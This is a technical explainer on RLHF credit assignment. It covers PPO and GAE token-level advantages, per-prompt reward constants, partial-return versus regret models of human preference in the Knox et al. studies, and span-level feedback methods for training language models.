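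The KL penalty divides exactly among the tokens, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The reward model's score doesn't divide this way, so a value function forecasts, at each point in the response, how much reward is still to come. As Lambert explains, this forecast includes the KL penalties. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both started the value function as a copy of the reward model, which had learned to score finished texts. The copy then had to learn to forecast from unfinished ones.

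A standard method called generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines the forecasts with the list of rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as the step that assigns credit to earlier tokens. With no discounting, it has two parts:

surprise = reward + forecast after the token − forecast before it

advantage = surprise + λ × advantage of the next token

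Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95. In an invented example with β set to 0.05, a model answers a question about Australia's capital with four words, "The capital is Sydney", and an end marker. The reward model gives the answer a score of −1. The model has become twice as likely to write "Sydney" as it was at the start, which subtracts 0.03 from the reward. The model is also slightly less likely to begin with "The", which adds 0.01. The other probabilities haven't changed.

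| Token | Reward | Forecast before | Forecast after | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −1.29 |
| capital | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.37 |
| is | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.44 |
| Sydney | −0.03 | 0.50 | −0.80 | −1.33 | −1.52 |
| End marker | −1.00 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The value function's forecast drops from 0.50 to −0.80 as soon as the mistake, "Sydney", appears. The bad score at the end is close to that forecast, so the end marker's advantage is only slightly negative. The words before "Sydney" get advantages nearly as negative as that of "Sydney" itself, because GAE passes 95% of each advantage back to the token before it. PPO will make all five tokens less likely.

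Blaming "The" does little harm in the long run. Other samples begin with the same three words but continue with "Canberra", and the three words then get credit. If the forecast of 0.50 is right on average, the credit and blame for these words cancel out over many samples, while "Sydney" is blamed every time. A λ of 0 would leave only the surprises and put the blame on "Sydney" at once, but the result would then depend entirely on the forecasts. If the value function's forecast had stayed at 0.50 after "Sydney", the end marker would have received almost all the blame.

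In longer responses, less of the training signal from the end reaches the beginning. In a 48-token summary, 9% of a prediction error at the last token reaches the first. Over 100 tokens, less than 1% does. Training for the early part of a long answer therefore depends mostly on nearby changes in the value function's forecast, so the value function must judge unfinished text well, even though no labeler has compared unfinished text.

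*From r to Q* calls it an "interesting contradiction" that researchers learn the reward as if for a bandit and then optimize token by token. Cai argues that the two views lead to the same update if the reward for the complete response counts for every token. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so weighting the update for the whole response by some number is the same as weighting each token's update by that number. In the example, each token would get −1.52, the total reward of −1.02 minus the initial forecast of 0.50. The token-level method differs from this only through the value function and λ. These make the update less noisy when the forecasts are good but distort it when they are bad, and some later algorithms do without them.

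### Scores for one prompt at a time

In all three systems, labelers compared only responses to the same prompt. Suppose two poems about autumn score 3 and 2, and two answers about treating a burn score 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73% of labelers will prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. Adding 100 to both poems' scores leaves the difference at 1, so the predictions stay the same. The labels therefore don't determine whether the better poem is better than the better answer about burns. Longer rankings don't determine this either, because all the answers in a ranking share a prompt.

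Labelers compare clips from different situations, such as a robot in mid-stride and another on its back. If the clips are equally long, these comparisons therefore leave only one constant undetermined, a number that could be added to the reward at every step in every situation. Whole-response comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, for a total of 33,000 in InstructGPT's training data. In practice, the reward model will give similar prompts similar constants, because it is one network with shared weights. But these constants depend on how the network happens to generalize, and no labeler has checked them.

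This gap doesn't matter for choosing the best response. Cai notes that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. In Ziegler and colleagues' formula for that policy, the probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β). Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

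The language model also can't choose its prompts, which the training program draws at random, so information about which prompts bring higher scores doesn't help train it. A robot's actions do affect whether it ends up standing or lying on its back, so its training has to reflect that standing is better. Labels that compared robots only from identical starting positions would give less direct evidence of that, although complete runs from one position could still show that falling leads to a worse result.

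The constants can still disturb training for a while. If the reward model scores every answer to some prompt around 5 and the value function predicts 0.50, then even bad answers score above the prediction, and PPO makes them more likely until the value function catches up. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to average zero over the starting model's responses, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Both adjustments set only the overall average, so the differences between prompts remain.

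Scores from a reward model trained this way are also only comparable between answers to the same prompt, because the labels only compare such answers. The model may give a dull poem a 3 and excellent medical advice a 1. Some researchers have gone further and interpreted InstructGPT's scores as an advantage function, which measures how far each answer falls short of the best one available.

### The wrong word or the wrong summary

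The summarization results started an argument on an online forum in 2020 about whether labelers should judge whole texts. One writer pointed out that people often object to particular tokens. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", the reader wants "Canada" to be less likely after "Paris, the capital of". That is a preference about the next token, and language models already assign probabilities to next tokens. OpenAI's method turned this preference into a vote on the entire text, trained a reward model to predict the vote, and then used reinforcement learning to work out which token was at fault. The writer proposed letting labelers select the bad tokens, then training the model directly to make those less likely and good ones more likely.

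Another participant replied that this was the same method with a horizon of one step. The writer agreed that the proposal could look like that, but only because it gave a reward at every token. Shortening the horizon while keeping OpenAI's single reward at the end would let the model learn only at its last token. In the example above, only the end marker would receive the −1.

Some of Stiennon and colleagues' data support the forum writer. When they tested the reward model on small improvements made by labelers, replacing "loved" with "liked" in one summary raised the score by 0.82, enough to move the predicted preference from 50% to 69%. In another test, they swapped the roles of the people in summaries, and the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Errors like these involve only a few words, and a labeler who has read the text could mark them in seconds.

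The argument for comparing whole texts is that meaning and correctness can depend on all of a text, including what comes later. "The capital is Sydney" is false, but "The capital is Sydney, according to a common mistake" is fine, and a labeler who stopped at "Sydney" would wrongly mark it as an error. Sentence order also matters. When the researchers shuffled the first three sentences of a Reddit post, the larger reward model preferred the original order 76% of the time.

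Omissions are the hardest errors to handle by marking tokens. In one Reddit post in the data, a woman was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and was having trouble with her bridal party. One summary said only that she thought she would cry and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues considered it entirely accurate but thought it missed the essence of the post. The other summary mentioned both problems but claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't said. Four labelers chose the summary with the false claim and three chose the accurate one. A labeler could have marked the word "doubts" in the false claim, but the accurate summary had no wrong word to mark, except perhaps the end marker, which came too soon.

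Omissions also mattered a great deal. The instructions listed capturing the essence of the post first, above accuracy. When labelers rated summaries separately for accuracy, coherence and coverage, the models trained on human feedback improved on all three, most of all on coverage. Marking bad tokens would probably have worked well for invented facts and mixed-up names, but much less well for coverage.

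In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues suggested that instead of comparing summaries, people could describe a summary's problems in words or propose a correction. Two labelers who disagree about which problem is most serious might still agree that both are real, and a description can mention something the summary leaves out.

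## What people judge when they see a short clip

Christiano and colleagues' formula predicts each choice only from the rewards inside the two clips, and they told their labelers to judge the same way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people choose this way.

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car driving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the second, the car starts out in danger and escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape reduces the second car's reward and the first car hasn't lost any yet. The researchers suspect that most people would still prefer the second clip.

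### Partial return and segment regret

Segment regret measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible actions, counting their effect on the future, whereas partial return adds up the rewards inside the clip. The definition of regret uses V*(s), the most reward that could still be collected from state s. V* assumes the best possible actions from that point on, unlike the value function in PPO, which estimates what the current policy will collect.

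When the outcome of every action is certain, the regret of one step is

V*(state before) − (reward + V*(state after))

The first term is the highest total reward available before the action. The part in parentheses is the highest total available after it, including the reward just received. The difference is how much the action lowered the highest available total, which is zero for a best action and positive for any other.

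A clip's regret is the sum over its steps. For two steps that lead from s0 through s1 to s2, with rewards r1 and r2, the sum is

[V*(s0) − r1 − V*(s1)] + [V*(s1) − r2 − V*(s2)]

V*(s1) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. In a longer clip, every state between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which leaves

segment regret = V*(start) − (rewards inside + V*(end))

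Partial return is the middle term of this formula. The other two terms describe how good the situation was at the start and end of the clip.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps toward the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away from it.

| | Toward the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
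| V*(start) | −5 | −5 |
| Rewards inside | −2 | −2 |
| V*(end) | −3 | −7 |
| Segment regret | 0 | 4 |

Knox and colleagues keep the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model but apply it to regret:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

If labelers judge by partial return, the two clips tie, and the predicted probability of picking either one is 50%. If they judge by regret, the predicted probability of picking the clip where the vehicle approaches the goal is 98%.

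If chance affects what happens, the definition of regret uses each action's average outcome instead of its actual one, so luck doesn't count. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return. But a ticket costs more than it pays on average, so buying one adds regret, and the amount is the same whether the ticket wins or loses. The negative of a step's regret is called the optimal advantage. It compares an action with the best one available, so it is never above zero.

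### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants learned a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either event ended the run. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, and some cells held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. After driving the van themselves, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips.

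Of the 143 people who took part, 58 did poorly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep. The researchers dropped both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers. They then gave each formula the game's true rewards and measured its loss in predicting these answers. A lower loss means a better prediction.

| Assumption about how people choose | Average loss |
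|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Segment regret | 0.573 |
| Start, rewards and end, with fitted weights | 0.548 |

Regret fits better than partial return, but neither predicts single answers well. Partial return's loss of 0.620 means it gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 54%, and regret's loss of 0.573 means roughly 56%. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because no formula can get below 0.693 when someone answers "same". Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any of the fits.

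For the last row, Knox and colleagues fitted the weights of the three terms to the data, then scaled them so that the weight on the rewards was 1. Partial return would give weights of 0 for the start, 1 for the rewards and 0 for the end, while regret would give −1, 1 and 1. The fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People counted where the van ended up almost as heavily as the rewards along the way, but they adjusted for where it began only about half as much as regret would, so a van that started in a good position got some undeserved credit.

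The gap between the two formulas depends on which clips are chosen. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the formulas disagree, and randomly chosen clips might produce a smaller gap. The participants also knew the price of everything in the game, which labelers usually don't.

The researchers also used the answers to learn a reward function under each assumption. With all the answers, both reward functions led to nearly perfect driving. When they split the answers into small sets of about 18 to 90, the regret assumption led to nearly perfect driving more often.

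Under partial return, the first 1,437 answers alone were not enough to learn a good reward function. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, the reward function learned under partial return from those answers scored −12.7, while the one learned under regret scored 0.999. Partial return did badly because both vans in a pair always made the same number of moves in the first round of clips, which left the zero point of the reward undetermined. The labels therefore couldn't rule out reward functions that made it better to keep driving than to arrive.

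Knox and colleagues therefore collected a second round with clips that ended early, such as a van arriving after one move compared with a van arriving after three. These comparisons provide information about the penalty for a move. When the researchers removed only these clips from the full data, the score fell back to −12.7. These clips aren't necessary when using regret, because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes the clips' regret.

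### Clips of 1 to 20 steps

Knox and colleagues also varied the clip length, using scripts instead of people to judge the clips. They created random versions of the delivery game (30 according to the paper's text, 100 according to its figure captions) and cut random clips of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps. One script judged by partial return and another by regret. Each labeled between 3 and 3,000 pairs, either without errors or with the errors that the logistic formula predicts. They then learned a reward function from the labels, assuming the same basis for judgment that the script had used, and counted the games in which it led to nearly perfect driving.

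The table shows how closely the ranking of clip lengths matched the ranking of results, averaged over seven data set sizes. A value of 1 would mean that longer clips always did better, and 0 would mean no relationship. The calculation used only lengths 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20.

| Labels | Rank correlation | Effect of longer clips |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, flawless | 0.80 | Large improvement |
| Partial return, with errors | 0.51 | Smaller but visible improvement |
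| Regret, flawless | 0.25 | Not statistically significant |
| Regret, with errors | 0.47 | Significant but very small improvement |

When the labels had no errors, regret did better than partial return on the shortest clips. At 10 steps, regret was better or about equal, and at 20 steps the two were similar, with partial return sometimes slightly ahead. When the labels had errors, regret was generally better, though partial return was occasionally slightly ahead.

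An example adapted from one of the paper's proofs shows why clip length matters so much more for partial return than for regret. A van can finish in one step with a penalty of 10, or in two steps with equal penalties. The two-step route is better if each penalty is 4, for a total of 8, but worse if each is 6, for a total of 12. A flawless judge who compares single steps by partial return gives the same answers in both cases, because the step with a penalty of 10 is always the worst one. A judge who uses regret picks the right first step each time, because the regret of that step already includes the penalty of the next one. Clips of two steps would solve this problem for partial return, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar one for any fixed length.

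Under partial return, a clip has to be long enough to show the consequences of an action, whereas under regret the labeler fills in any consequences the clip leaves out. The scripts could do this perfectly because they had the exact value of V* for every cell, so the test shows how little clip length matters for an ideal judge of regret. It also kept the number of labels the same at each length, so the 20-step clips covered 20 times as many steps as the single-step clips. Knox and colleagues suspect that longer clips cover more combinations of events but make it harder to work out which step deserves the credit.

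In the earlier robot experiments, scripts compared single frames in 2017 and segments of up to 50 steps in 2026 by adding up their true rewards, which is partial return. In the gridworlds, longer clips helped most when preferences were based on partial return. If people judge partly by regret, the robot experiments may overstate how much longer clips improve a reward model trained on human labels.

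### Regret labels read as rewards

Most systems still assume that labelers judge by partial return, and many of them work well. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) asked what such a system learns if its labelers judge by regret instead.

Training fits a number to each step so that the sums over the clips predict the choices. If the choices follow regret, the fitted numbers are the optimal advantages. In the example with the goal five steps away, a step toward the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, although the true reward of both is −1. The reinforcement learning algorithm then uses these numbers as rewards.

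If the numbers are exact, the mistake doesn't change which policy is best. No run can total more than 0, and a run totals exactly 0 only if every action in it was a best action. This is true for any discount factor, because the future total under perfect play is always 0. In principle the learner doesn't need reinforcement learning, since it can choose the action with the highest number in each state.

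The mistake can speed up learning. It amounts to potential shaping with V* as Φ for each state. A first step toward the goal gets −1 − 4 + 5 = 0, and a first step away gets −1 − 6 + 5 = −2, which are the optimal advantages. The learner can then tell immediately after each step whether it was optimal. In 100 gridworlds, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 flawless labels than from the true rewards.

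Errors in the learned numbers can cause bad behavior because the labels again don't determine a constant that can be added to every number. When a van drives around a block in four moves on ordinary road, the exact numbers add up to −4, the lap's true reward, because V* cancels once the van is back where it started. If every learned number is too high by 1.5, the lap totals 2 instead. The van can repeat it forever, so it never makes its delivery. Numbers that are too low can make the van end a run too early. Suppose the best plan is to circle forever over coins whose reward exactly offsets the penalty for driving, so that each lap totals 0. If every number is too low by 0.1, each four-move lap totals −0.4, and the van ends the run.

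Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in a preprint of the same paper, checked this prediction in 1,080 runs. In each run they compared a policy that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that chose the action with the highest number. The two policies did equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, whether the loop with the highest total had a positive or negative total correctly predicted which policy did better.

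The bias shrinks if some clips continue past the end of a run, with the reward fixed at 0 for every later step. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, this moved the highest number in each state closer to 0 but not all the way. They think their analysis may explain why assuming partial return works so well in practice, but they warn against relying on it, because the labels don't determine the direction of the remaining bias.

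### Training people to follow a formula

Researchers can also try to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used the delivery game again. The researchers first displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the number. With about 40 people in each group, choices moved significantly toward whichever measure was displayed.

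Nobody could display these numbers in a real project, because calculating them requires the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal. The researchers therefore taught people to work out one of the two quantities. Ten people in each group practiced with feedback and then labeled 50 pairs. Both groups followed their formula significantly better than an untrained group. The rewards learned from their labels were better after training in regret but worse after training in partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse rewards to the limits of what partial-return labels can determine, so following that formula faithfully doesn't guarantee a good result.

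In another experiment, people trained on the van game then labeled clips of a spaceship traveling to Earth. Those who had learned partial return still followed it, but those who had learned regret followed it no better than untrained people did. The regret group also reported more difficulty concentrating, and it had less room to improve, because untrained people's choices already fit regret better than the partial return group's choices fit partial return.

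Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. Each group had only nine people, so the study could easily have missed small effects. Christiano and colleagues' instruction to judge only the clip resembles the question about immediate outcomes, and it may have kept their labelers closer to partial return than the people who watched the van.

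### Turns in a conversation

In 2024, Knox and colleagues applied the same analysis to InstructGPT and similar systems. They treated the conversation so far as the state and the complete response as a single action, so each labeled segment has length 1. In the 2023 preprint, they also said that writing the response token by token is only a practical way of choosing that action. The next step of the task begins when the user replies.

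A chatbot's conversation can have many steps, each of them one response. If the reward model's score is the reward for one response, reinforcement learning would normally maximize the sum of the scores over the conversation. InstructGPT-style training instead maximizes each response's score separately, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. (The discount between tokens is a separate setting and is usually 1.) Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained. The labels provide no basis for it either, because a discount applies only to later steps and each labeled segment has only one step. Under partial return, labelers would produce the same reward function whether they cared about the whole conversation or only the next response.

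The regret view removes the need for a discount of 0 without changing the training code. If labelers judge by regret, the score estimates the response's optimal advantage, which already includes the effect on later turns. Choosing the response with the highest score at each turn is then the best policy for the whole conversation, whatever the discount.

In an invented example, a user reports that a program crashes without giving details. The chatbot can guess at a fix (response A) or ask for the error message (response B). A is worth 2 to the user now and leaves at most 1 to gain later, while B is worth 0 now and leaves 5 to gain later. The best possible total is 5, so A has a regret of 2 and B has a regret of 0. A labeler who judges by partial return picks the guess 88% of the time, and one who judges by regret picks the question 88% of the time. Training a chatbot toward the higher score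 reproduces what the labelers favored in both cases, so it learns to ask only if they judged by regret.

In slides for a talk on the 2024 paper, Knox, Stone and colleagues hypothesize that people who label chatbot answers judge by regret. Their evidence about people comes from three-step clips of a van, and a labeler who reads one response may or may not think about the turns that could follow.

The two views would require different algorithms if labelers compared segments of several turns. With a discount of 0, partial return would count only the first response, as the slides point out, while regret would add up the shortfalls of every response. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice of formula to matter more in such settings, but as far as they know, developers haven't widely adopted training on multi-turn interactions.

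### Complete answers and fragments

For complete answers to a single prompt, the two formulas agree. The quantity inside the logistic function for regret can be written as three differences:

regret of B − regret of A = [V*(start of B) − V*(start of A)] + [rewards in A − rewards in B] + [V*(end of A) − V*(end of B)]

Both answers start from the same prompt, so the first difference is zero. If the task ends when the answer is complete, the last difference is also zero, because no more reward can follow either answer. Only the difference in partial return is left. The derivation also requires each step to have only one possible outcome, which is true of text because each new token is added to the text so far. Knox and colleagues state the general rule in their 2022 paper. The two formulas coincide when the segments have the same start, each step has only one possible outcome, and no more reward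 is possible after the segments end.

A response in the middle of a conversation meets the first condition but not the last. Nobody knows exactly how the user will reply, and some replies leave more to gain in the rest of the conversation than others.

Fragments of text usually fail the last condition too. If the only reward comes at the end of a response, every fragment that stops earlier has a partial return of 0, so the partial return model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either of any two such fragments. Knox and colleagues mention the same problem in chess and Go, where a player gets no reward until the game ends. Regret can still differ between two unfinished fragments, because one may allow a better answer than the other.

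Fragments from different places can also have different starting points. A clear sentence may come from a good explanation or from a muddled one that it can't fix. Someone judging by regret would fully account for the earlier text. If readers account for it only half as much as they should, as the people who watched the van did, they will tend to prefer the sentence from the good explanation even when both writers did the best they could from where they started.

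Judging by regret can also shift the blame for a factual error to a later token. A model that has written "The capital is Sydney" can still continue with "according to a common mistake", so V* may hardly have dropped. Someone judging strictly by regret would put little blame on "Sydney" and most of it on the token that ended the sentence without a correction. Most readers would probably blame "Sydney", since they don't expect the model to correct itself.

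### When the best policy is unknown

The same problem applies to robots. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) argue in *SP3O* that labelers may not know the best policy, so they may be unable to estimate how far an action falls short of it. They would have to understand how the environment responds to every possible action, including ones they have never seen anyone take. *SP3O* instead assumes that people extrapolate from the behavior they see and roughly predict how the current policy will continue.

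Knox and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2022. They had designed the delivery game so that people could easily recognize bad moves but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. Regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did. But a grid of 100 cells with a price list is much easier to understand than a walking robot or a long argument.

The learning algorithm has a similar problem, because it needs V* to calculate regret, and V* changes every time training adjusts the reward function. To handle this, Knox and colleagues prepared a set of policies in advance and estimated V* from whichever did best under the current rewards. That worked for a reward function with six features. In the 2023 preprint, they list estimating the optimal advantage for complex tasks, such as language, as a research challenge.

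The human studies don't show whether people imagine perfect play or more of what they have just watched. Knox and colleagues calculated the value of each clip's start and end assuming perfect play, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left a formula that drops this assumption for future work. A van heading away from its destination looks bad under either assumption, so a test would need clips in which the van is in a good position but its driver is likely to waste it.

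## Asking people to mark parts of a response

In 2020, the same year the forum writer wanted labelers to select bad tokens, translation researchers ran an experiment of this kind. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten students read German machine translations of English talks and highlighted the wrong words. Training gave each highlighted word a weight of −0.5 and every other word 0.5, then maximized the weighted sum of the words' log-probabilities. This made the highlighted words less likely and the others more likely. The method needed neither a reward model nor a value function.

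Training on about 1,000 marked sentences raised the translation system's BLEU score from 23.9 to 24.6. Training on about 1,000 sentences the students had corrected by hand gave the same score, but correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Training with randomly placed marks raised the score to only 24.1.

The researchers also tested how much the positions of the marks mattered. They gave all the words in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words the student had marked, and the score was still 24.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing how bad each sentence was. Marks can't narrow down the location of an error much within a single sentence, though, so their positions may matter more in chatbot answers, which are much longer.

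### How a highlight differs from a clip

Someone who highlights parts of a response has usually read all of it, while a labeler comparing clips sees only the clips. The person highlighting therefore doesn't have to guess how the text continues, and has no reason to mark "Sydney" if the sentence goes on to call it a common mistake.

Annotators also usually judge a highlighted passage on its own rather than against another, so highlights help set the zero point that comparisons leave open, the line between acceptable and unacceptable. A highlight shows which side of that line the passage is on, but not how far from it, unless the annotator also rates how serious the problem is.

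Annotators choose which passages to highlight, so unmarked text is ambiguous. It may be good, or the annotator may have missed a problem or not bothered to mark it. Kreutzer and colleagues treated all unmarked words as correct. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), labelers instead rated every step of a math solution as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or about 11 per solution. Rating every step is possible when solutions are written in steps, because everyone judges the same units.

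Robots can learn from marks too. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method by Cui and Niekum in which a robot shows a complete run and a person divides it into good and bad segments. As *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) points out, people can then judge actions in context and label many steps by dividing the run in a few places, but they need software that displays the run and lets them mark it. Text is easier to mark because readers can see a whole passage and select part of it with a mouse.

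### Three kinds of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used marks to train reward models. Their language model answered factual questions using passages from Wikipedia. Fifteen workers, chosen through a qualification test, marked errors in about 2,850 answers for training. They looked for three kinds of problem, and the researchers trained a reward model for each:

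| Problem | Unit that gets a reward | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 if clean, −1 if not | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 if clean, −1 if not | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A score | 0.3 |

Each reward goes to the last token of its unit. Suppose an answer has two sentences without commas. The first is relevant and true, so its last token gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The second is relevant but false, so its last token gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, plus the weighted score for completeness. PPO then updates the model as usual, but the value function no longer has to trace a single final reward back to the false sentence.

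For comparison, the same workers chose between whole answers, and the researchers trained another model on those choices. In a test on 200 questions, people found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in the answers of the model trained on marks than in the other model's. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Training on whole-answer choices reduced factual errors but increased irrelevance and repetition.

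Overall preferences were closer. People preferred the answer from the model trained on marks 30.5% of the time and the other model's answer 24.5%, with ties in the other 45%. If all 200 questions counted, that is 61 wins against 49, a gap that chance could easily produce. So the experiment gives good evidence that the model trained on marks made fewer of the kinds of errors people marked, but only weak evidence that people liked its answers better.

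Wu and colleagues also report that the completeness model predicted the better answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences. They conclude that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault. However, a program built the completeness pairs by checking which source passages each answer covered. Such pairs are probably more consistent than human choices, which would make them easier to predict.

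Marking parts of a response also changes who decides how much each fault matters. A labeler choosing between whole answers weighs a false statement against an omission, but here the researchers did so by setting a weight for each reward. When they raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, with more factual errors and less complete information. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the source.

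Rating more qualities doesn't always improve a reward model. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models that predict how much people like AI-generated images. Models that first estimated qualities such as brightness and realism did worse than one trained directly on people's overall ratings. The detailed ratings came from an AI model and applied to whole images, so this result doesn't show whether marking the location of faults would help. Detailed feedback helped in a controlled test where the researchers knew which qualities mattered.

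### The same total, paid earlier

In the question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues changed both what people labeled and when the model received rewards. In another experiment, they changed only the timing. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward.

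Suppose the rating starts at 0, then goes to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 over three sentences. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and 0.1, which add up to −0.6. The single reward would be 0.4. The intermediate ratings cancel in the sum, so for a given prompt the sum and the single reward always differ by the same amount, and both versions favor the same texts.

The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also reduced toxicity faster during training. Sentence rewards can therefore help even when they add nothing to the judgment of the whole, because they make policy credit assignment easier. However, the two versions used different settings, chosen to make the texts similarly fluent, including a KL penalty three times as strong for the single reward.

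In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), rewards for single statements led to more accurate text than rewards for sentences or whole responses. An AI model made the judgments behind these rewards, so this experiment also doesn't show how well people can make them.

### Highlights become rewrites

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) let people highlight the parts of a response they liked or disliked. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered each question twice, with access to the document.

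In a pilot study, three annotators highlighted passages in 100 responses and explained each highlight in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then highlighted passages in both responses to each question, ticked their reasons and chose the better response.

The resulting data set has 277 responses with 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones. The highlights contain about 115,000 words, or an average of 79 per highlight. The average highlight was therefore closer in length to a paragraph than to a phrase, and much coarser than the token marks proposed in 2020.

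CH-Wang and colleagues used the highlights to make training pairs rather than rewards. They gave Llama its own response with the highlights and reasons, and had it rewrite the disliked passages one at a time from beginning to end. A response with five disliked passages became a chain of six versions. They paired each version with the next and treated the later one as the better response.

To train on these pairs, the researchers tried direct preference optimization (DPO) and three related methods. DPO needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. Training still compares whole responses, but the two in each pair are nearly identical. In DPO's formula, each response's score is a sum over its tokens, so everything before the edit cancels, just as shared steps cancel when clips overlap.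 DPO sometimes failed on pairs this similar, and a variant called APO-down worked best for all the rewritten data.

The table compares the trained models with ratings that work like chess ratings. Every kind of training pair uses the same documents and questions.

| Training data | Pairs | Rating from people | Rating from an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
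| Final rewrites, as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Human choices between two responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighboring versions, random sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighboring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The best model scored 169 points higher than the one trained on human choices, which means that people should prefer the best model's responses about 73% of the time. The human ratings come from only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the gap's 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. The AI judge made 2,898 comparisons and found a larger gap.

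Training on a single pair, the original response and its final rewrite, worked almost as well as training on the full chain of step-by-step rewrites, and neither people nor the AI judge reliably preferred one over the other. Much of the gain over ordinary choices between two samples probably came from having a better response to learn from. Those choices can only favor something the model already wrote, but CH-Wang and colleagues found that the final rewrite was often better than any response sampled directly.

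The experiment also doesn't show how much the human highlights contributed. The researchers didn't test having Llama criticize and rewrite its responses without highlights, or with random ones like the random marks in the translation study. Llama might have improved many of the passages anyway.

### How long marking takes

Annotators took 455 seconds on average to highlight both responses, tick reasons and choose a response, 9% longer than the 419 seconds that choosing alone took. The extra 36 seconds are hardly enough to make ten highlights and tick about 40 reasons from scratch. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators already work out such reasons in their heads when they choose between long responses, so marking mostly records work they would do anyway.

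People spend much of their time reading the response, whether or not they also mark parts of it. But they compare robot clips in a few seconds, so adding even one highlight could double the work.

Wu and colleagues report that their two kinds of feedback each took about six minutes per question. In that time, workers either marked one answer or compared four. Marking therefore took about four times as long per answer, although it also included finding missing information and writing a corrected version. The comparisons produced about 15,000 training pairs, and the marks produced about 15,400 labeled sentence parts, 5,000 labeled sentences and 6,800 completeness pairs.

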